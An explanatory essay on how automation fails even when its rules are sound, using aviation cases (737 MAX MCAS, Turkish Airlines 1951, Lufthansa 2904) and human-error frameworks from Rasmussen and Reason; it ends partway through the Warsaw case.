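# How automated systems fail when the rules are sound: execution, context and human-automation collaboration

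## Rules, automation and the people who supervise it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, such as stopping a lift at the right floor or holding an airliner at its altitude. Much of it runs on rules, which here means instructions of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Both machines and people can follow rules. A circuit follows one when it turns on a cockpit light under a set condition, and a pilot follows another when they see the light and reach for the checklist that goes with it.

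Automation can do harm because a rule is bad or because of the way a sound rule is carried out. A rule has a *rule fault* if it prescribes the wrong action even in the situations it was written for. An *execution failure* is harm caused by how, when or on what information a machine or a person carried out a rule that was sound for its intended cases. For example, the machine may act on a false reading, run in conditions nobody foresaw, run without its operator's knowledge, or depend on a person who has no time to respond.

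### The six steps of a rule

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) breaks an automatic action into stages. Sensors turn physical quantities into signals. Condition logic tests the signals, and if the test succeeds, the system starts a task, which motors or other actuators carry out. If a person supervises the machine, it then shows them what it is doing, and they either step in or leave it alone.

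A household thermostat goes through all six steps. Its rule is "if the room is colder than 19 °C, run the boiler". That rule is hard to fault for a house in winter with the windows shut, but the outcome can still go wrong at every step.

| Step | In the thermostat | A failure that leaves the rule sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A sensor on the wall measures the air temperature | A lamp below the sensor warms it to 22 °C while the room is at 15 °C |
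| Testing the condition | The thermostat compares the reading with 19 °C | Someone has opened the windows to air the room; the reading is correct, and the boiler heats the street |
| Starting the action | The thermostat sends a start signal | The radio link to the boiler drops the signal |
| Carrying it out | The boiler fires and a pump moves hot water to the radiators | A valve sticks and the radiators stay cold |
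| Reporting to the operator | A flame symbol appears on the display | The symbol means only that the start signal went out, so it appears even if the boiler never lit |
| The operator's response | The resident resets the boiler or calls an engineer | The fault alert reaches the resident abroad, and the pipes freeze before anyone can get there |

The lamp causes a problem because the thermostat cannot directly test whether the room is warm, which is what the resident cares about. It tests a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the state that matters, in this case the air temperature at one spot on one wall. The open windows are a different problem because they lie outside the rule's *design conditions*, the range of situations it was designed for, and the rule contains no condition about windows.

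How many of those conditions a designer can list in advance depends on where the system operates. Van Paassen and colleagues compare a lift with a car. The lift runs in a shaft that its owners keep clear, and its doors open at a fixed number of floors, so a designer can define and measure nearly everything it will meet, which isn't possible for a car in street traffic. Even in an aircraft cabin, designers can fail to foresee what will happen. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with a device that opens the cockpit door if the cabin loses pressure. When one of these aircraft lost a door plug in flight, the device opened the cockpit door as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

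Rules in aircraft work like the thermostat's but have more conditions. MCAS, a system on the same 737 MAX, was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Van Paassen and colleagues list three conditions in the original version: the angle of attack (the angle between wing and oncoming air) was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps on the wings were fully retracted. If all three held, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and it repeated this for as long as they held. The last two conditions are normally met whenever a pilot flies by hand with the flaps up, so whether MCAS acted then depended on the angle-of-attack reading, which came from a single sensor. After two fatal crashes, Boeing added two conditions. The aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors must now agree to within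 5.5 degrees, and MCAS must not already have acted during the same episode.

During the last two steps, reporting and response, the machine and its operator have to stay in agreement. If they act on different assumptions about the situation or about who is doing what, the result is a *coordination failure*, which can happen even when every sensor and motor works.

### What is in the cockpit

Much of the research on these failures concerns airliners, so readers need a rough idea of what the equipment does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, publishes guidance for pilots, including the handbook chapter *Automated Flight Control*. The chapter describes the simpler autopilots of small aircraft, but the principles also apply to airliners.

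An *autopilot* moves the aircraft's control surfaces through servos, devices that turn electrical commands into motion. A companion unit, the *flight director*, does the calculation. If a pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees with a knob, the flight director uses the current heading and bank to compute which way to turn and how steeply, usually at 30 degrees of bank or less, and the servos roll the aircraft. With the autopilot off, the flight director can still show the result on the pilot's display as a pair of bars, which the pilot steers to match.

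The *autothrottle* (autothrust in Airbus's version) sets engine thrust. Thrust is only one way to control speed, since an aircraft also slows when its nose rises and speeds up when its nose drops. Cockpit automation switches between the two methods, and pilots have to know which one it is using.

The *flight management system* is an onboard computer that combines data from the aircraft's other systems to help the pilot control the horizontal and vertical flight path. It can also manage thrust and track fuel. Pilots enter a route as a series of waypoints, and when the aircraft reaches one, the computer moves on to the next.

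All of this equipment works in *modes*. A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and how it responds to the same input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player and turns off the television instead, because the remote was in TV mode. An autopilot in navigation mode follows the programmed route. In heading mode, it disregards that route and holds the heading set on the knob, as the FAA puts it, "until fuel starvation". In vertical speed mode, it tries to hold whatever rate of climb the pilot selected, and if that rate is more than the engines can sustain, the aircraft will fly itself into a stall. Nothing has broken in that case, and the FAA notes that the equipment "will usually perform exactly as programmed".

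A mode can be active or armed, meaning it will take over once some condition is met. A pilot might start a climb in vertical speed mode with the altitude mode armed. At the chosen altitude, the altitude mode takes over and the aircraft levels off. A rule triggers this change, without the pilot pressing anything at that moment.

Pilots keep track of modes on a display called the *flight mode annunciator*. According to the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary (*Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, 2024), it usually runs across the top of the main flight screen and shows which vertical, lateral and thrust modes are armed or active. Most of the buttons for selecting modes are on a separate panel. Instructors teach pilots to check the annunciator after pressing a button, because the press doesn't guarantee that the mode engaged.

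Warnings are also rules, and their action is to alert the crew. The *stick shaker* rattles the control column when the aircraft's sensors indicate an approaching stall. The *ground proximity warning system* sounds an alarm when, for example, the aircraft is sinking too fast close to the ground. Congress required this system in 1974. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) reports a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flying into terrain, along with many complaints from pilots about false alarms.

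Finally, some rules are written on paper or a screen for people to follow. A *standard operating procedure* is a written sequence of steps that an organisation requires its staff to follow, and a *checklist* is a tool for checking that a crew has set up the aircraft correctly for a phase of flight or a malfunction. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) says a procedure should make clear its purpose, when and under what conditions to use it, who performs each step, how, and how to confirm that the job is done. Such a procedure has a condition, an action and a report, as an automated rule does. With electronic checklists, sensors tick off some items and the crew has to tick off the rest.

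### What the two pilots do

At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots is the *pilot flying* and the other is the *pilot monitoring*. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always engaged in flying the aircraft, even when the autopilot is on, and should hand over to the other pilot before starting any task that would distract from flying. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any departure from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary.

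The pilot monitoring intervenes in stages. If the aircraft drifts slightly above its approach path, the pilot monitoring says so, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and corrects. If two such calls in a row get no response, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control", takes over and breaks off the landing. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The FAA preferred the new name in its advisory circular *AC 120-71A* (2003) because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important monitoring is.

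Airliners keep two pilots in the cockpit, even though the automation flies more precisely than they do, because designers cannot foresee everything. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), the work of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, lists as the first of its 29 findings that pilots frequently mitigate risks and that the aviation system relies on this by design. The safety case for the automation therefore includes the crew's response, and a rule may be judged sound only because someone assumed a pilot would catch its failures.

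### Skill, rule and knowledge

Most researchers in this field use the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's terms to describe what such a person can do that the machine cannot. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that runs without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule learned from experience, a colleague or a manual. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to work out what is going on from an understanding of the system, choose a goal and test possible plans, often only mentally. People can use the same gauge as a cue for a rule or as evidence to reason from, but they find it hard to switch from one use to the other. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony that operators of the Three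 Mile Island nuclear plant gave to Congress after its accident. One had interpreted his gauges using an emergency procedure that assumed the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated. Another recalled the crew searching several procedures for the right one, but nobody had written a procedure for that situation.

Van Paassen and colleagues apply the same three levels to machines, and find that cockpit automation has the first two but lacks the third. They imagine a person watching MCAS's input signals on the two flights that crashed. The angle-of-attack reading indicated a stall from the start, yet the aircraft gathered speed and climbed normally. Anyone who knew what MCAS was for and how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS had no step for making that inference, which was left to the pilots, whose instruments did not show the angle-of-attack reading.

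### How the research began

The study of these problems developed around 1980, when microprocessors had made it practical to automate much of what pilots did by hand. Wiener and Curry, writing for NASA, argued that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be. The pressure to automate was strong, because investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error and, according to one analysis they cited, a 3% saving on fuel could raise a large airline's profits by 23%. NASA also held a workshop with the industry to draw up research questions, which Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener recorded in *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*.

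The field's best-known idea comes from Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. In practice this means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Researchers still use "irony" in this sense. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that increases the problem, and apply the idea to training, procedures and design as well as automation.

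In the 1990s attention moved to the cockpit, which by then was full of computer screens and flight management systems. Billings (1991) set out design guidelines for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. At Ohio State University, Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together a study of pilots' experience with the flight management system, an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it, and an essay on mode errors. A version of the essay appeared in 1995 as *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, a quote from a crew. The FAA published a review of crews and their automation in 1996, and the 2013 working group set out to update it.

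Between them, these researchers and their successors in medicine, driving and computing have described several routes by which a sound rule can end in harm:

- The rule acts on a false reading, or on a true one in a situation outside its design conditions.
- The operator believes that one mode is active when another is (*mode confusion*), or the automation does something, or fails to do something, against the operator's expectation (*automation surprise*).
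- The operator checks too little because the automation has usually been reliable (*complacency*), or follows its advice, or relies on its silence, against other available evidence (*automation bias*).
- Control passes from the automation to a person, a *takeover*, with too little time or too little recent practice.
- A person follows a written procedure into a situation that it does not fit.
- The automation stops to wait for a human decision, and the decision comes late or not at all.

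## Telling an execution failure from a faulty rule

After an accident, investigators can nearly always name a condition that would have prevented it, which makes almost any rule look faulty. The psychologist James Reason made a more careful distinction for human mistakes, starting from Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour.

Reason's *Human Error* (1990) divides rule-based mistakes into those that misapply a good rule and those that apply a bad one. A later chapter, Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), gives an example of each. During a flu epidemic, a family doctor misses meningitis in a feverish child. The doctor's rule, that a fever in an epidemic is probably flu, is good but does not fit this child. A technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. That rule is bad in any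 signal box, because a wire left in place can touch its old contact and feed current to a signal that should be red.

Reason listed several causes for the misapplication of good rules, and the doctor's case can illustrate most of them. The rule has been right for every child that winter, so this is the *first exception*, and the doctor has not learned to look for one. The child may also have a stiff neck, which is evidence against the rule. Reason called such evidence a *countersign*. It comes mixed with signs that fit the rule, such as the fever, and with irrelevant facts. A full waiting room adds *informational overload*, which makes the countersign easier to miss. Because of *rule strength*, the doctor also tends to choose a rule that has often succeeded over one rarely used, even if the stronger rule matches the patient only in part. Reason also listed general rules (broad rules are used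 more and so become stronger), redundancy (experienced people learn to check a few telling cues and skip the rest) and rigidity (people stay with a familiar rule when a better one is available).

Reason called a flaw in the "if" part of a rule an encoding deficiency, meaning that the rule describes the situation wrongly or leaves out a feature that matters. He called a flaw in the "then" part an action deficiency, meaning that the action is wrong, is clumsy, or usually works but carries an unacceptable risk.

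Only some of this carries over to machines. Rule strength, redundancy and rigidity come from habit, and a fixed program has no habits. More importantly, the doctor knows far more about sick children than the rule contains, and misapplying the rule means not using that knowledge. The original MCAS checked only its three conditions. An airspeed that rose normally was a countersign for anyone watching, but the program did not use it. The rule is therefore much harder to separate from its misapplication in a machine of this kind.

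### Two ways to classify automation failures

Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only breakdowns of the automation itself, while the broad one also includes any misunderstanding by its operator. The paper uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition and proposes categories based on how failures come about.

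An *elementary* failure is the isolated failure of one component, such as a loss of power. A *systemic* failure arises from how equipment, logic and functions work together, for example when sound software receives bad data. An *interaction breakdown* is a mismatch between the automation and its operators, such as a mode the operators cannot see. A separate group covers *human and organisational slips and misconceptions*, such as switching the automation off by accident.

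Van Paassen and colleagues built their alternative on Rasmussen's levels. In a *basic* failure, the hardware breaks or loses power. In a *design-induced* failure, the automation works as programmed, but its designers had a different goal from the user's or did not foresee the situation. A *coordination* failure leaves the operator unable to observe, understand or control what the automation is doing. Their *systemic* failure is a complex interaction among several automated functions, their surroundings and the people in charge, so the category is wider than the systemic failure described above.

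The two schemes agree on mode confusion and differ on much else.

| Event | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and sends a false reading to software that works | Systemic | Basic |
| Automation runs outside its design conditions | Systemic | Design-induced |
| Pilots misread which mode is active | Interaction breakdown | Coordination |
| One bad reading sets off several alarms and functions, and the crew cannot sort them out | Systemic, with an interaction breakdown | Systemic |
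| An operator switches the automation off by accident | Human or organisational slip | No separate class |

The disagreement over the failed sensor matters most here. If the failure is basic, the mechanic replaces the sensor and nobody has to examine the rule, but if it is systemic, someone also has to ask why the software relied on that sensor.

The 2023 categories also left out a designer's failure to foresee a situation, such as the cockpit door that slammed into a lavatory. In a 2024 reply to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that they should have included this kind of failure from the start, and they published a revised version. The revision also separates older aircraft, where one failed component disturbs many independent functions, from newer ones with integrated automation.

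Some commentators wanted more than a revision. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" but an unsafe event still follows. For that job, the kind of failure matters less than what the crew could see. The two authors answered that this view was needlessly self-limiting, and that researchers should understand how automation fails before they choose a remedy. Both positions seem reasonable for their own purposes. A pilot in trouble needs a clear display whatever the cause, but an engineer needs to know the cause to decide whether to change a display, a sensor or a line of code.

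Among other objections, Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, said that the scheme mixes causes with effects. It lists accidental deactivation as a human slip, for example, although a badly designed switch may be the cause. She also said that the slips category blames operators for what designers and organisations did. The scheme's developers replied that a taxonomy sorts events and does not have to model their causes, and that they had already attributed most of the slips to poor usability, inadequate training, workload and similar factors. They did reword some entries to prevent misdirected blame.

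Endsley also pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the thirteen kinds of failure on the list. This is the most serious objection, because teaching operators to distinguish kinds of failure is of little use if the distinction doesn't affect how they respond. The authors accepted that the evidence was missing and said they were running simulator studies of systemic failures in nuclear plants. Their main aim had been to widen the range of failures that experimenters use.

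Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, also worried about blame. The label "automation failure" directs an inquiry towards the technology, and "human performance challenges" directs it towards the operator, but neither holds the organisation to account for failing to test. Chiou suggested using overlapping labels instead of exclusive categories, so that everyone responsible for part of a failure is brought into the same discussion. The 737 MAX crashes support this suggestion. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the two crashes as a failure to show pilots what the automation was doing. This diagnosis concerns the interaction between pilots and automation, and it is compatible with a faulty sensor and a faulty rule.

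### The objection that every harmful rule is faulty

Neither classification settles whether the rule was at fault when a machine worked as programmed and still did harm. Some engineers hold that it always was. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who works on software safety, has long argued that software involved in accidents has usually done what its specification required. In her view the flaw lies in the requirements, which rest on a wrong picture of the system that the software controls or leave out some of its possible states. Chiou quotes her complaint that such accidents "have received less attention than component failure accidents". Turned against the idea of an execution failure, the argument has four premises:

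1. A rule for a machine has to give an acceptable result in every situation in which the machine will run it.
2. In the accident, the machine ran the rule as written and the result was harm.
3. The situation differed in some respect from those in which the rule works, and a further condition could have tested for that difference.
4. A rule that lacks a condition it needs is an incomplete requirement, and an incomplete requirement is a faulty one.

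If all four hold, the rule was faulty from the start and the accident only revealed the fault. A stuck valve seems to be an exception, because the machine did not carry out the rule, but someone determined to blame the rule could still say it should have included a check that the valve had moved.

The usual reply is that no finite rule can list every exception. Suppose the owner of the thermostat in the previous section fits a contact to each window so that the boiler stops when one is open. A jammed contact will now leave the house cold, and the rule still doesn't cover an open front door. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that designers work from stories and imagined scenarios, which cannot cover a setting as open as a street. If a missing condition is enough to make a rule faulty, nearly every rule used outside a closed setting like a lift shaft is faulty, and calling a rule faulty no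 longer distinguishes the Clapham technician's habit from a decent thermostat's rule.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because a requirement can limit harm without listing the causes. "Stop the boiler and raise an alarm if it has run for six hours and the room is no warmer" covers the open window, the stuck valve and many causes nobody has thought of. So a designer who left out a simple limit can't be excused on the grounds that no rule is complete. Leveson's own method for analysing hazards is meant to identify constraints of this kind.

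A better reply is that the two diagnoses call for different repairs. The lamp under the thermostat's sensor makes it read 7 °C too high. An engineer who blames the rule might raise the threshold from 19 °C to 26 °C. This works until someone moves the lamp, and then the boiler heats the room to 26 °C. Moving the lamp instead of changing the threshold would have been easier and safer. The objector can accept this and say that "rule fault" and "execution failure" only tell an engineer where to start. That may be right, but it is a good reason to keep both terms.

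The objection does expose a weakness in the definition of an execution failure, which requires a rule that was sound for its intended cases. After an accident, a manufacturer could defend any rule by saying that the fatal case was not one of them. To prevent this, the intended cases must cover whatever the people who wrote the rule had good reason to expect, including breakdowns in the parts the rule depends on. Premise 3 then requires more than a condition that could have prevented the harm. The people who wrote the rule must also have been able to see that they needed that condition.

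### MCAS as a test case

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

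Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the aircraft's larger engine casings made it less stable in pitch just before a stall. Pilots could pull the nose up through the last few degrees more easily than the certification rules allowed, so Boeing added MCAS, software that compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The basic rule, to trim the nose down near a stall, was sound for that purpose. Boeing kept it in the redesign, and regulators approved it again.

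The choice of input was a fault in the rule. MCAS relied on a single vane that sticks out into the airflow, where objects can hit it, although the aircraft had a second one. In 2015, before the accidents, one of Boeing's certification staff asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. In Reason's terms this is an encoding deficiency, because the "if" half of the rule didn't compare the two vanes, which the aircraft could already do.

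The "then" half of the rule was worse because it let MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), MCAS reset whenever the pilots released the electric trim switch on their control columns, however briefly they had pressed it. If the false high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, so the pilots' own corrections triggered the next push.

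The system also did not account for its earlier commands. Each new command moved the stabiliser by a further increment, whatever the stabiliser's position. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, the size of the increment depended on the angle of attack and on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The 8.5 seconds that van Paassen and colleagues give for one activation is therefore better read as a typical duration than a fixed one. The FAA found that after several commands the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the control surface that a pilot moves by pulling on the column.

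The original MCAS rule is sound if judged only on the cases it was intended for. In a real approach to a stall, trimming the nose down reduces the angle of attack, the reading falls, and the rule's condition is no longer met. The repetition did harm only because the reading was false and nothing that MCAS or the pilots did could change it. But a designer has to expect sensors to fail, and a limit on the total movement would have protected the aircraft without anyone having to predict why a reading might be wrong. In this respect, the objection that every harmful rule is faulty is correct about MCAS.

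The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, by contrast, was an execution failure, because the written rule was sound but people either carried it out badly or didn't carry it out at all. According to the FAA's summary of the Indonesian report, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and nobody noticed. Boeing's installation test would have caught the error, and investigators confirmed that the test works, but they could not establish whether the mechanics had performed it properly. The cause of the Ethiopian sensor failure is disputed. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the sensor's vane off, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left its evidence out of their report.

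A warning that should have helped did not work on about 80% of the fleet. It was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but the software activated it only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The rule was sound, so this too was an execution failure, although a software error caused it, rather than anything that happened in flight.

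The remaining part is the response Boeing expected from pilots. Van Paassen and colleagues write that designers and test pilots assumed crews would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist. The checklist was reasonable for a stabiliser that runs away on an otherwise normal flight. But in the accidents, the same false reading also fed the captain's instruments, which showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. It set off the captain's stick shaker and warnings about low airspeed and unequal forces in the controls. The pilots were already dealing with several problems when MCAS first moved the stabiliser, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS.

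Better instructions to pilots after the first crash did not make up for the fault in the rule, which is some evidence about how such faults can be repaired. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It called the order an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software, but until that was done the rule stayed the same and the remedy depended on the pilots. Boeing had also informed every operator about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, as the NTSB pointed out when it called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the electric trim, but at their speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

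The redesign dealt with both kinds of failure. Besides the two new conditions, the FAA describes a movement limit that stops MCAS while the pilots still have enough elevator to control the aircraft. The FAA also required a working disagreement alert, an independent check after each sensor repair, and eight new or revised crew procedures with extra training. Its principle was that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. Applying this principle beyond MCAS, engineers found a separate, extremely remote computer fault that would have needed a quick response from the pilots, and Boeing added a monitor to shut it down automatically.

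The official investigators also gave more than one diagnosis of the accidents. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they criticized the design, its certification, the pilots and the mechanics. The Ethiopian report put more weight on the machine. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes its probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS that the crew had not commanded, due to a false sensor reading. Some people's claim that the automation had not failed at all is true only if "the automation" means the software without the sensor that fed it or the alerts that should have explained its behavior.

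### Machines that can reason about context

Much of this argument assumes that a machine has only its rule to go on. Van Paassen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that artificial intelligence was "by no means really 'aware'" of context, environment and goals. That still holds for the flight software discussed here, since the redesigned MCAS tests more conditions than the old one but doesn't reason about them. For AI in general, that view is out of date. Given a description of what MCAS is for and the readings from the Lion Air flight, a current language model can conclude that the sensor had failed, which van Paassen and colleagues expected only a human observer to do.

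A system that does reason about context can misapply a good rule, as Reason's doctor did. Suppose an AI agent is told to delete temporary files older than 30 days, and it finds a folder named "temp" that holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The contents are a countersign that the agent can recognise, so its instruction can be sound without a condition for every such folder. This weakens the objection that a missing condition always makes a rule faulty. But the person who wrote the instruction then relies on the agent to notice the exception in time, much as Boeing relied on its pilots.

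## Sound rules acting on false readings or in unforeseen conditions

Like the thermostat, an airliner's automation relies on proxies. Its proxies for a landing include the weight on the wheels, how fast they turn, and the height measured by a radio altimeter, which times a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. When these proxies are misleading, the automation can make two kinds of error.

| | The aircraft is on the ground | The aircraft is in the air |
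|---|---|---|
| **The proxies indicate a landing** | Correct action | The machine acts when it should not |
| **The proxies do not indicate a landing** | The machine does not act when it should | Correctly, nothing happens |

Both errors are dangerous. Spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after touchdown, remove lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they stay down, the aircraft may run off the end, and if they rise fully just before landing, it may drop.

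A stricter condition for raising the spoilers makes them less likely to rise in the air but more likely to rise late after touchdown. Suppose each of the two main landing gear legs has a switch. Each switch is wrongly closed in the air on 1% of flights and closes too late after touchdown on 5%, independently of the other. If either switch can raise the spoilers, they rise in the air on 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of flights, and they rise late only when both switches are late, which happens on 0.05² = 0.25%. If the rule requires both switches, the spoilers rise in the air on 0.01² = 0.01% of flights and rise late on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

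| Condition for raising the spoilers | In the air, per 100,000 flights | Late on the ground, per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Either switch closed | 1,990 | 250 |
| Both switches closed | 10 | 9,750 |
| Any two of three switches closed | 30 | 725 |

The third row shows that an extra measurement can ease the trade-off, although the designer still has to choose how many switches must agree. The assumption that the switches are independent may not hold. A landing on one wheel in a crosswind, for example, can delay a switch even if it has no defect, and a fault in a shared component can affect every switch at once.

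### Turkish Airlines 1951: a landing rule runs in the air

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) traces the accident to a rule that normally runs in the last seconds of a landing. The autothrottle reduces thrust to idle if four conditions hold:

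- The radio altimeter reads less than 27 feet.
- The flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle used the left one and switched to the right one only if the left one signalled a failure. On this flight, the left altimeter intermittently gave false readings from shortly after take-off, including a height of −8 feet, but marked at least some of them as valid. The investigators never found a single cause. The false height did not affect thrust until the other three conditions also held.

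At 10:23:49 the crew selected flaps 15, which met the second condition. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway at 2,000 feet and only a short distance out, so it was above the glide path, the radio path that slopes down to the runway. To reach it, the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. This ended the altitude hold, and at about 10:24:20 the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The pilots had no reason to find this odd, because an aircraft that has to descend steeply and slow down needs little thrust.

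The aircraft reached the glide path at 10:24:46, at 1,300 feet and 169 knots. The engines should have supplied thrust again as the aircraft slowed to its landing speed, but they stayed at idle. The right autopilot, which used the working altimeter, raised the nose to stay on the glide path, and this slowed the aircraft. At 10:25:23 the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. The stick shaker started 24 seconds later, at 460 feet and about 107 knots.

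The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which apparently interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The crew switched the autothrottle off but did not apply full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left, and Boeing's flight tests showed that recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

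The pilots had several signs of trouble. The captain's display had shown −8 feet, false landing gear warnings had sounded, and the third pilot had mentioned a radio altimeter failure. "RETARD", the name of the landing mode, appeared on both main displays. Later the speed reading turned amber and its frame flashed. But the crew were still working through the landing checklist. They should have finished it by 1,000 feet or broken off the approach. They also had no way to tell that the altimeter was affecting the thrust, because their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying.

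The Board found in tests that this type of autothrottle responded to the false height as its designers intended, yet the Board called the design unsafe. Both findings can be right because the design involved two rules. The rule to reduce thrust just above a runway is sound. The rule for choosing an altimeter, carried over from the original 737, gave priority to the captain's side. It was meant to deal with a failed altimeter, but it worked only if the altimeter detected its own failure.

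Boeing also had reason to expect this kind of failure from at least 2004. That year its safety review board discussed two flights on which negative readings had activated the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. Few reports reached the company, and the failure rate it calculated stayed within the certification limits. The Dutch investigators questioned that calculation because it divided the failures by all flying hours, although the landing mode is dangerous only on approach. Pilots also did not report most of the false readings. The crashed aircraft's recorders contained 148 false readings in 1,143 flights, and the landing mode had come on too early on two recent flights.

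Since 2006, Boeing had been installing a software fix in new 737s that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it, and the Board's tests showed that it did not always work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012) required airlines to check which software their flight control computers had and correct it if necessary. The FAA (2014) then gave airlines 36 months to replace the older autothrottle computers on 497 US aircraft, an order that AVweb's *FAA Proposes 737 Autothrottle AD* links to the Amsterdam crash. The deadline fell in September 2017, more than eight years after the accident. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its pilots' regular simulator training.

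### Lufthansa 2904: the brakes wait for a landing

The opposite error contributed to the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, in which a pilot and a passenger died. Poland's investigators, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, set out the conditions for braking in their *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

- **Spoilers** rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
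- **Reverse thrust**, which redirects the engines' thrust forwards, requires compression on both legs.
- **Wheel brakes** in their normal mode require the wheels on both legs to turn faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

These conditions prevent the spoilers and reverse thrust from working in the air. In an ordinary landing, the aircraft's weight meets them quickly. At Warsaw, however, earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the Lufthansa crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. A weather front was crossing the airport with heavy rain. The tower's wind information was out of date, and the aircraft landed with an 18-knot tailwind, over its limit of 10. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

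| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | The right main wheels touch |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | The crew has selected full reverse thrust; nothing happens |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | The left leg registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | The spoilers are fully up |
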